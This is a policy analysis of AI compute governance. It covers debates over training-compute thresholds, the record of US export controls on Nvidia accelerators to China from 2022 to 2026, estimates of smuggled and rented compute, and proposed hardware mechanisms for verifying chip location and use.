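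Part of Hooker's evidence is that small recent models often beat large older ones. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, from 2023, on common tests. Parameter counts exaggerate the contrast, because the smaller model was trained on far more text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴ (180 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens). Falcon therefore had more than twenty times as many parameters but used about five times as much compute. Even a fivefold difference within a year or so makes a fixed compute threshold an unreliable measure of ability.

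In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look through notification, testing and risk assessment. They accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that no regulator should decide on safety measures from it alone. But a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when a regulator can still act, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Counting operations also costs much less than testing abilities, and outsiders can in principle check the count against hardware records, while a developer may be able to influence test results.

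This defence works well against the charge that thresholds catch harmless models. If the consequence is a notification and some tests, a false alarm costs little compared with the tens of millions of dollars the company has just spent. The defence works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which never get the closer look. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models partly remedies this, but only if the Commission hears about them.

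The defence is also hard to apply to export controls. A chip limit is a filter too, but the exports it catches are often refused, so a badly placed limit does much more damage. A chip's TPP is also even less directly linked to eventual harm than a model's training total, because officials have to set the limit before anyone has decided what to run on the chip.

Both sides want the thresholds updated over time. Hooker suggests a threshold that changes with the field, for example by covering a set percentage of each year's largest models, together with other indicators of risk. Heim and Koessler also recommend regular updates and additional measures. The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. In California, a state department reviews the definitions each year and can recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

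## Case histories: what export controls on AI accelerators have done since 2022

US officials have revised the limits on chip exports several times since October 2022. After each change, Nvidia redesigned its products for China or lost sales there, and Chinese companies looked for computing power elsewhere. The controls are the longest test so far of compute governance against a state with the money and motive to get around it.

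### The October 2022 rule and the H800

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if both its arithmetic and its connections to other chips were fast. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100, slowed the connections, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. An H800 exchanged 400 gigabytes a second with other chips, compared with 900 for an H100. Both modified chips stayed legal to sell there until the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the rule a year later.

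The table gives estimates of Nvidia's legal sales to China. They come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 count by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, and draw mostly on Epoch AI's data.

| Period | Chip | Number sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
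| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

In the first year of the controls, Chinese buyers legally bought about two and a half times as much Nvidia computing power as in the previous two years. They might have bought more without the controls, since demand was rising everywhere, but the controls did not stop them from building training clusters.

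The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the number sold. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that rivalled the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, everyone was suddenly saying that China had caught up.

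DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule for training compute took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The run cost little partly because it was small, and the $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The chips were also legal, and their arithmetic was as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that the October 2022 rule set its limits in the wrong place, but weak evidence about the rules that replaced it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

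### The October 2023 rule and the H20

After the October 2023 rule closed the gap that had allowed sales of the H800, Nvidia designed the H20, which had much slower arithmetic than the H100 but more memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold were equal to 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 1.8 million in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. The rule made training much harder, because a developer needed almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100 and then had to link them together. It did far less to limit the number of users a Chinese company could serve.

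In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which ended sales that had been worth almost $18 billion. Smugglers then moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China by July, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The chip most in demand was the B200, which is about 15 times as fast as the H20. Alibaba and ByteDance also moved more of their training to data centres in South-East Asia, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. The licence requirement therefore seems to have pushed some buyers from the H20, which they could buy legally, towards stronger chips they had to rent or smuggle.

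The government reversed its decision in July 2025, but sales did not resume. In August Chinese regulators steered state-backed bodies away from the H20, and buyers cancelled many contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

### The rule that nobody enforced

The Biden administration had tried to deal with diversion through other countries in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the controls before then as a simple line around China and a small handful of other countries. The new rule would have governed how many accelerators companies could ship to most of the world, where buyers could install the chips and how buyers had to secure them.

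Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists the official reasons, including the burden on industry and resentment in countries the rule had given "second-tier" status.

Nobody can say how well the rule would have worked. The bureau promised a replacement but did not issue one for 18 months. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres that served Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

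Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied, so BIS confirmed it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them there from a Malaysian company.

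### The B30A and the H200

In November 2025 the White House blocked the B30A, a slower Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimated that the B30A would still have been more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reports that Nvidia had already sent samples to some Chinese customers.

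A month later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, with a 25% charge on each chip. The H200 is older than Blackwell but has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. Tom's Hardware reports that officials hoped the sales would slow China's drive for chip independence while the US continued withholding the newest chips. The January 2026 rule then set the conditions, including the cap on sales.

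*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts that cap at 890,000 chips and concludes that reaching it would raise China's total processing power more than 250% above its projected level for 2026. This implies a projected level of roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make that year. So the percentage is probably too high, but 890,000 H200s would still provide nearly twice as much computing power as China had legally imported in all previous years.

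Few H200s seem to have reached China. ChinaTalk left them out of its April count because the orders were unconfirmed and their regulatory status appeared unresolved. Chinese officials had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and had considered making them buy Chinese accelerators as well. In November 2026, The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* still described the shipments as limited.

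### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent any Nvidia chip, even one in the United States, but most seem to have preferred renting chips in South-East Asia. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, suggests that they wanted to avoid American intelligence agencies, which can collect information more easily from data centres in the United States.

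INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. A B200 does arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. If INF Tech's chips were all B200s and ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would take 16 weeks to repeat GPT-4's training run and more than seven years to repeat Grok 4's. At the same 40%, Tencent's would take 17 days to repeat GPT-4's and 14 months to repeat Grok 4's.

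Tan cites INF Tech to show that a single renter may be too small to matter, but Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips. Customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. Chinese companies also build and run data centres there. Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) found that they were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in August.

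### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents out computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. According to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and press reports describe it as the region's largest importer. Investigators want to know whether some of those chips went on to China.

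The public evidence against Megaspeed is a discrepancy between two counts of its GPUs. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or at places Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI's smuggling model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says it complies with US export rules.

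The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) adds that Singapore is looking into possible false declarations and Malaysia into possible re-exports. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on the government's trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. More than two years of inquiry had not publicly established where the chips were, even though Megaspeed was a very large and conspicuous buyer.

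### The November 2026 rule

The rule on remote access was the first serious attempt to restrict renting. It limits rented computing power and also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). In Singapore this favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators. The Singaporean government responded that it was exploring ways to give its own companies "trusted access" (The Straits Times, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

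A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised necessary measures (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Chinese AI companies had tried to secure overseas capacity before the rule appeared.

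ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. The bureau expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year and will judge them case by case, without published criteria. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could move its work from Malaysia to Virginia. Tan had warned in May that closing only the foreign route would encourage such moves.

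By late November, Reuters had reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) was delaying new models because it had less access to advanced accelerators, and Bloomberg had reported spare computing capacity in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* links both developments to the rule. Spare capacity would make sense if operators were already turning Chinese customers away, but existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so any effect this early would come from companies acting ahead of the deadline.

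### How much computing power got through

ChinaTalk's April count divides China's AI computing power by source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

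More than half of the total comes from the two sources that are hardest to measure. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI began with public allegations, which add up to almost 300,000, discounted them for errors, and then scaled them up to account for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate would be very different if the true share were 10% or 80%. Epoch AI combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells.

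CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

Documented cases involve much smaller amounts. C4ADS found about $15 million worth of restricted chips in a limited set of procurement and shipping records, and thinks the true volume is higher. Trade statistics may reflect a larger flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but countries often record the same trade differently, and not every server contains accelerators.

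Estimates of how much of China's AI compute is rented also vary. The Institute for Progress expects the share to be about a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the same study in ServerNews, gives the figures as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. ChinaTalk put the share at over a third in April and, after changing its model, at a fifth in November.

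Rented chips may matter more than their share suggests. In a November model, ChinaTalk estimated that they make up a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, it had doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But training needs fast links between the chips inside a cluster, not between the cluster and the developer, so progress reports from Malaysia can reach Beijing a fraction of a second late without disrupting it.

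A companion ChinaTalk article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated the total from how much AI people in China use and also got 2.8 million. This match gives only limited support for the figure, because the second estimate depends on the assumption that 20% of China's accelerators are working at any moment. The plausible range is 10% to 30%, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

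### The hardware behind Chinese models

Developers do not always disclose which chips they used. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counted only two models developed exclusively in China that had been trained on Chinese chips. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, told Reuters in late 2025 that training leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. This is one analyst's inference, and even if it is correct, the companies could have rented the chips legally.

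There are also signs of a shortage. Moonshot paused new subscriptions when its servers were nearly at capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. But cloud companies elsewhere had also sold out of GPUs in 2026, so a shortage in China doesn't by itself show that the controls caused it. Liang's complaint is better evidence, because he named the ban and said DeepSeek had the money.

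### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, and that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind. It calculated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China bought and which number format developers used.

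A lead of only six months might seem small for a 16-fold advantage in compute. Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese companies stay close by renting and smuggling American chips and by distilling American models, a charge that China rejects. If the supporters are right, closing these routes would widen the lead. ChinaTalk estimates that ending remote access would add six months. A delay of that length could matter a great deal if a new model had dangerous abilities and governments needed time to prepare.

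This position would be hard to defend if a Chinese company matched the best American models after training only on Chinese chips. DeepSeek may provide a test, since it plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. The position would also be harder to defend if the lag stayed at six months after Chinese companies had largely stopped renting.

The case for buying time also depends on someone using that time. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, and getting no clear answer.

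### Do they help Huawei?

Nvidia argues that the controls give its Chinese rivals a protected market, and that selling chips keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that China's market for AI chips could reach $50 billion by 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China fell from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion in 2025.

The software argument is the most persuasive. Few developers would choose to rewrite working CUDA programs for Chinese accelerators, but a ban gives them a reason to, and later users of the same chips benefit from the work. DeepSeek is already moving its software from CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Once Chinese developers have switched, lifting the controls might not bring them back to CUDA.

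The effect on Chinese manufacturing is less clear. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory restrict what Chinese factories can produce, regardless of demand. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* therefore argues that H200 sales would do little to slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the total computing power of Huawei's chip output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes four million chips that year, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

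Nvidia's argument would look weak, at least on manufacturing, if Chinese chip production stayed near these forecasts for several years while domestic buyers waited for supplies. It would also look weak if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely and orders for Huawei's kept growing at the same rate.

### Beijing's own restrictions

Washington reopened sales to China of the H20 in July 2025 and of the H200 in January 2026, but sales stayed low both times. The Chinese government had discouraged or limited purchases. This suggests that US policy no longer determines how many chips Nvidia sells in China, and that the controls are not the only cause of the company's losses there. It also weakens the case for using H200 sales to keep China dependent on US chips, since the Chinese government can limit purchases.

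Chinese companies do not necessarily share their government's reluctance to buy American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance were keen to place large orders for the H200. Lee reports in *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs* that large companies moved their training abroad as Beijing ordered them to stop developing models on foreign hardware. If Beijing dropped its restrictions and these companies bought H200s up to the American cap, that would show demand had survived and Beijing's reluctance had been temporary or a bargaining position.

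Beijing's policy may be a result of the controls. The US government banned the A100 and then its replacement, and later restricted the H20, so Chinese officials had good reason to treat Nvidia as an unreliable supplier. Chinese regulators also questioned whether Nvidia's location-verification software could be used as a backdoor. To the extent that these worries explain the policy, it supports Nvidia's claim that the controls have driven customers away.

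### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them, which nobody can observe. DeepSeek might have trained a better model with more chips, or it might have had less reason to make its methods efficient, though its engineers would still have wanted to save money, as American developers do.

Chinese companies would probably have had less computing power than their American rivals even without export controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026*, from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, cites both tighter access to financing and export restrictions as reasons why Chinese developers have taken a different approach. Some unknown part of the 16-fold gap in compute is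 therefore due to a shortage of money.

Comparing the periods before and after a rule doesn't isolate its effect, because rules take effect slowly and buyers anticipate them. Developers were still training models on H800s from 2023 long after the ban on selling them, and Chinese companies booked overseas capacity before the November 2026 rule. The H20 episode of 2025 comes closest to a clean test, since the American restriction lasted only about three months. It gives some evidence about how buyers respond to a ban, but it was too short to show any effect on the quality of models.

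The rule on renting could provide a longer test if the Commerce Department enforces it after February 2027. But Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, a few weeks before the rule took effect. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from losing access to chips rather than to the output of American models.

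## Engineering tests: tracking accelerators and checking their use

Investigators have still not publicly established where about 50,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs went. Export rules depend on somebody being able to check on a chip long after it ships. The chip's location is the easiest thing to check, followed by who uses it, what kind of work it does and how much training it has done.

| What a regulator wants to know | Method | State in December 2026 |
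|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Timing its replies to known servers | Working product |
| Who uses it | Cloud companies' customer records | In everyday use |
| What kind of work it does | Programs that classify its activity | Research results from cooperative users |
| How much training it has done | Tamper-resistant meters and training logs | Proposals |

### Where a chip is

A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record the reply in advance. The server also times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

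greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds is at most 800 kilometres away. The nearest large Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

A slow reply is much less informative. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in Bangkok, 1,400 kilometres from Singapore, might take 25 milliseconds to reply. Judging by that reply alone, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 kilometres of Singapore, including parts of southern China, and only a server closer to Bangkok could rule China out. The method is weakest near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so two milliseconds of unexplained delay there would make the result useless.

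An owner who wants to cheat can delay the chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The weak point is that if the chip's key leaked, another computer could use it to answer from an approved site.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. In April 2026, Ansari rated the software version of this method as "near-term", meaning it needed engineering work but no fundamental research.

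### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia was already developing a way to locate its chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional update that estimated a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The update used the chips' confidential-computing functions, which hide a customer's code and data from whoever runs the machine and can also sign messages.

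The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It is mainly a tool for data-centre operators to monitor the health of their GPUs. In early November Nvidia made it compulsory for cloud companies in South-East Asia that wanted to be official partners. But by default, operators did not have to share their chips' locations with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

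On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out its accelerators) outside the United States. These customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence works as a management tool, but its value against smuggling is unproven. Nvidia's statement gives no error rate and no example of a diverted chip that the tool has found. The company said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million in 2026. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that nobody yet knows when Nvidia's verification requirement starts,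 which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

Smugglers are unlikely to install it. A chip that never reports could still be a useful lead if somebody keeps a list of the chips that should report. Ansari also gives a near-term rating to a registry that tracks each advanced chip from factory to disposal.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have given exporters 180 days to fit advanced chips with location verification and required them to report diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026.

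The revised version allows a year and leaves the method more open. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, and estimates that ten extra officials would cost the government $12 million by 2031. These options differ greatly, because an attestation is only as reliable as the company that signs it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that the text specifies "periodic" audits, which need not be surprise visits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is fair, because an owner with enough warning could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

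The committee's text calls for techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, so it could require timed replies but not the on-chip meters researchers have proposed.

Industry representatives have said different things in public and in private about whether even timed replies are feasible. In March 2026 SIA, the chipmakers' trade association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

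By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks whom Eastland cites in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Who uses it

A location check cannot show who has logged in. A chip can sign a statement about its own identity, but only contracts and company registers show who the customer is and who owns it. The rule on remote access therefore relies on checks by suppliers.

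Cloud companies already hold much of the other information a regulator would want. Their billing records cover which accelerators a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, propose that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and trigger a warning at a fixed fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at any code or data. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, so if that were the threshold, a warning at one-tenth of it would come after about 7 million H100-hours.

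Ansari rates billing records as deployable now. But each provider sees only its own customers, so it would miss a run split among several providers. Billing records would also miss a developer that owns its chips, because no provider would report it.

### What kind of work it does

To enforce the exemption for recommendation systems, regulators would need to know what kind of work a chip is doing, because these systems run on the same chips as language models. One way to find out is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on records of how jobs use power, networks, processors and memory.

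People usually quote an accuracy of 95% for this method, on data from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster. Ansari takes the figure from a paper by Heim and colleagues and describes it as accuracy in "identifying AI training across ten different model architectures". It is unclear from this wording whether the classifiers separated AI training from other jobs or only told one kind of neural network from another. Telling networks apart would be useful for managing a cluster, but success at it would not show how often a classifier mislabels a climate simulation as AI.

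Even on the more favourable reading, 95% accuracy would leave a regulator with many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large jobs are AI training runs, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. That could still be accurate enough for deciding where to ask questions, but not for cutting off a customer.

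Some of the signals exist because AI uses specialised hardware. Training consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so researchers at RAND, an American research institute, suggest measuring multiply-and-add operations as a share of all instructions. Numerical precision should help too, because training keeps the matrix units busy with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations need 64. The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips.

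Power use is a weaker signal because any large computer can use a lot of electricity. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training.

The specialised signals distinguish AI from other computing better than they distinguish training from inference. Training and inference use the same matrix units, and reinforcement learning already mixes the two. According to Ansari, classifiers can currently tell them apart, but this may become harder as their patterns converge.

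These results also come from users with no reason to hide what they were doing. Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against users who deliberately make training look like something else. Disguising training would probably slow it down, and a test would have to measure by how much. Classifiers are also less accurate when a developer splits training across several providers.

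### How much training it has done

A regulator who knows where all the chips are can work out the largest possible training run without any new technology, because a cluster of known size can do only so many operations in a month. Finding out how much computation was actually used for training is much harder, because a chip's operation counter does not record which model the operations were for, or whether they were used for training or for answering customers' questions.

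Shavit proposed a way of linking the work to a particular model in 2023. In Ansari's account, the scheme has three steps:

1. During training, software built into the chip regularly takes a snapshot of the model's parameters and calculates a short fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered the snapshot. The chip stores the fingerprint or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. Inspectors choose a sample of chips and collect their fingerprints.
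3. The developer supplies a record of the training run that explains the fingerprints. Inspectors can rerun parts of the training to see whether each snapshot leads to the next.

Sampling keeps the workload manageable. If 1% of a country's accelerators were used in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the country had 50,000 accelerators or five million. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so the scheme depends on a complete registry.

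Rerunning the training would normally reveal the developer's data and methods. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, but Shavit considered this too slow for large models and suggested that both sides use a neutral cluster they trust. The checking method is also unfinished, since existing versions rely on rules of thumb and nobody has yet proved them secure.

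Petrie's embedded off-switches would directly limit how much work a chip could do. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, would each control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. A signed licence would give the blocks an allowance, which would run down as the chip worked. An allowance of about 10²¹ operations would last an H100 30 days at 40% of its peak speed. When the allowance ran out, the blocks would stop their circuits, and the chip would not work without a new licence.

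Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. Even if each block needed four times as many, the blocks would use only 2% of the chip's transistors, so security is a bigger problem than space.

A later design by Petrie and colleagues (2025) moves the checks to a separate "guarantee processor". It would sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor all instructions and data passing in and out. It could count operations, keep records of training and enforce a licence. Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single flaw could defeat it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the monitoring would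 slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security could take several years.

As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack. The closest working product is the confidential computing in chips such as the H100, which can sign a report about the software that controls the chip. Designers built this feature to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company, not a regulator from the chip's owner. It also worked on only one GPU at a time, according to the sources Ansari cites, though Nvidia had said it might change this in its next generation.

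### Ansari's ratings

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear in more than one level because they have an easy and a hard version.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks, location by timed reply, chip registry |
| Needs research and development | On-chip meters, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
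| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several parties sign, limits on networking built into the chip |

Ansari then asked which mechanisms suit domestic rules, agreements between two states, treaties with many members, and industry self-regulation. Domestic rules can rely mostly on the first two levels, because a government can order its own companies to keep records and admit inspectors. Six mechanisms form the core of treaty verification, and four of them are the examples in the third row. Ansari concluded that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are also the least mature.

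The other two core mechanisms, physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain, are much further along. A treaty could begin with these, but if inspectors can count chips and not check how they are used, they could enforce only a limit on the number of chips.

Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are based on one author's reading of published work, not on tests or a survey of engineers. They can also go out of date quickly. Fleet Intelligence became generally available a month after Ansari rated software location checks as near-term. For the harder mechanisms, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work had started in April 2026, they would be widely deployed between late 2031 and 2034. By Ansari's more pessimistic estimate, chip manufacturing could have spread so widely by about 2032 that nobody could require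 the new designs.

Gomes, who supports checks built into chips, says existing hardware is an unsolved problem because nobody can add a sealed processor to chips already in use. These older chips' share of the world's computing power would fall quickly if production kept growing at its recent pace. But people could still use them to train models as large as today's, which would matter if such models turned out to be dangerous.

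No design has to withstand every attack. Ansari argues that cheating should cost companies more than compliance, and that cheating by states should leave evidence for inspectors to find. A state laboratory might be able to open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. A flaw planted at the factory would be far more serious, because every chip from that production run would have it.

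### Objections from chip makers and buyers

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Nvidia said its chips had no "kill switches" and that nobody should require them. There is a good engineering reason for concern, since anyone who stole the keys could use the switch. This objection is much weaker against a location check, which needs no command for stopping the chip. Fleet Intelligence is also open source, so a buyer's engineers can read the code, although that does not let them inspect the chip's circuits.

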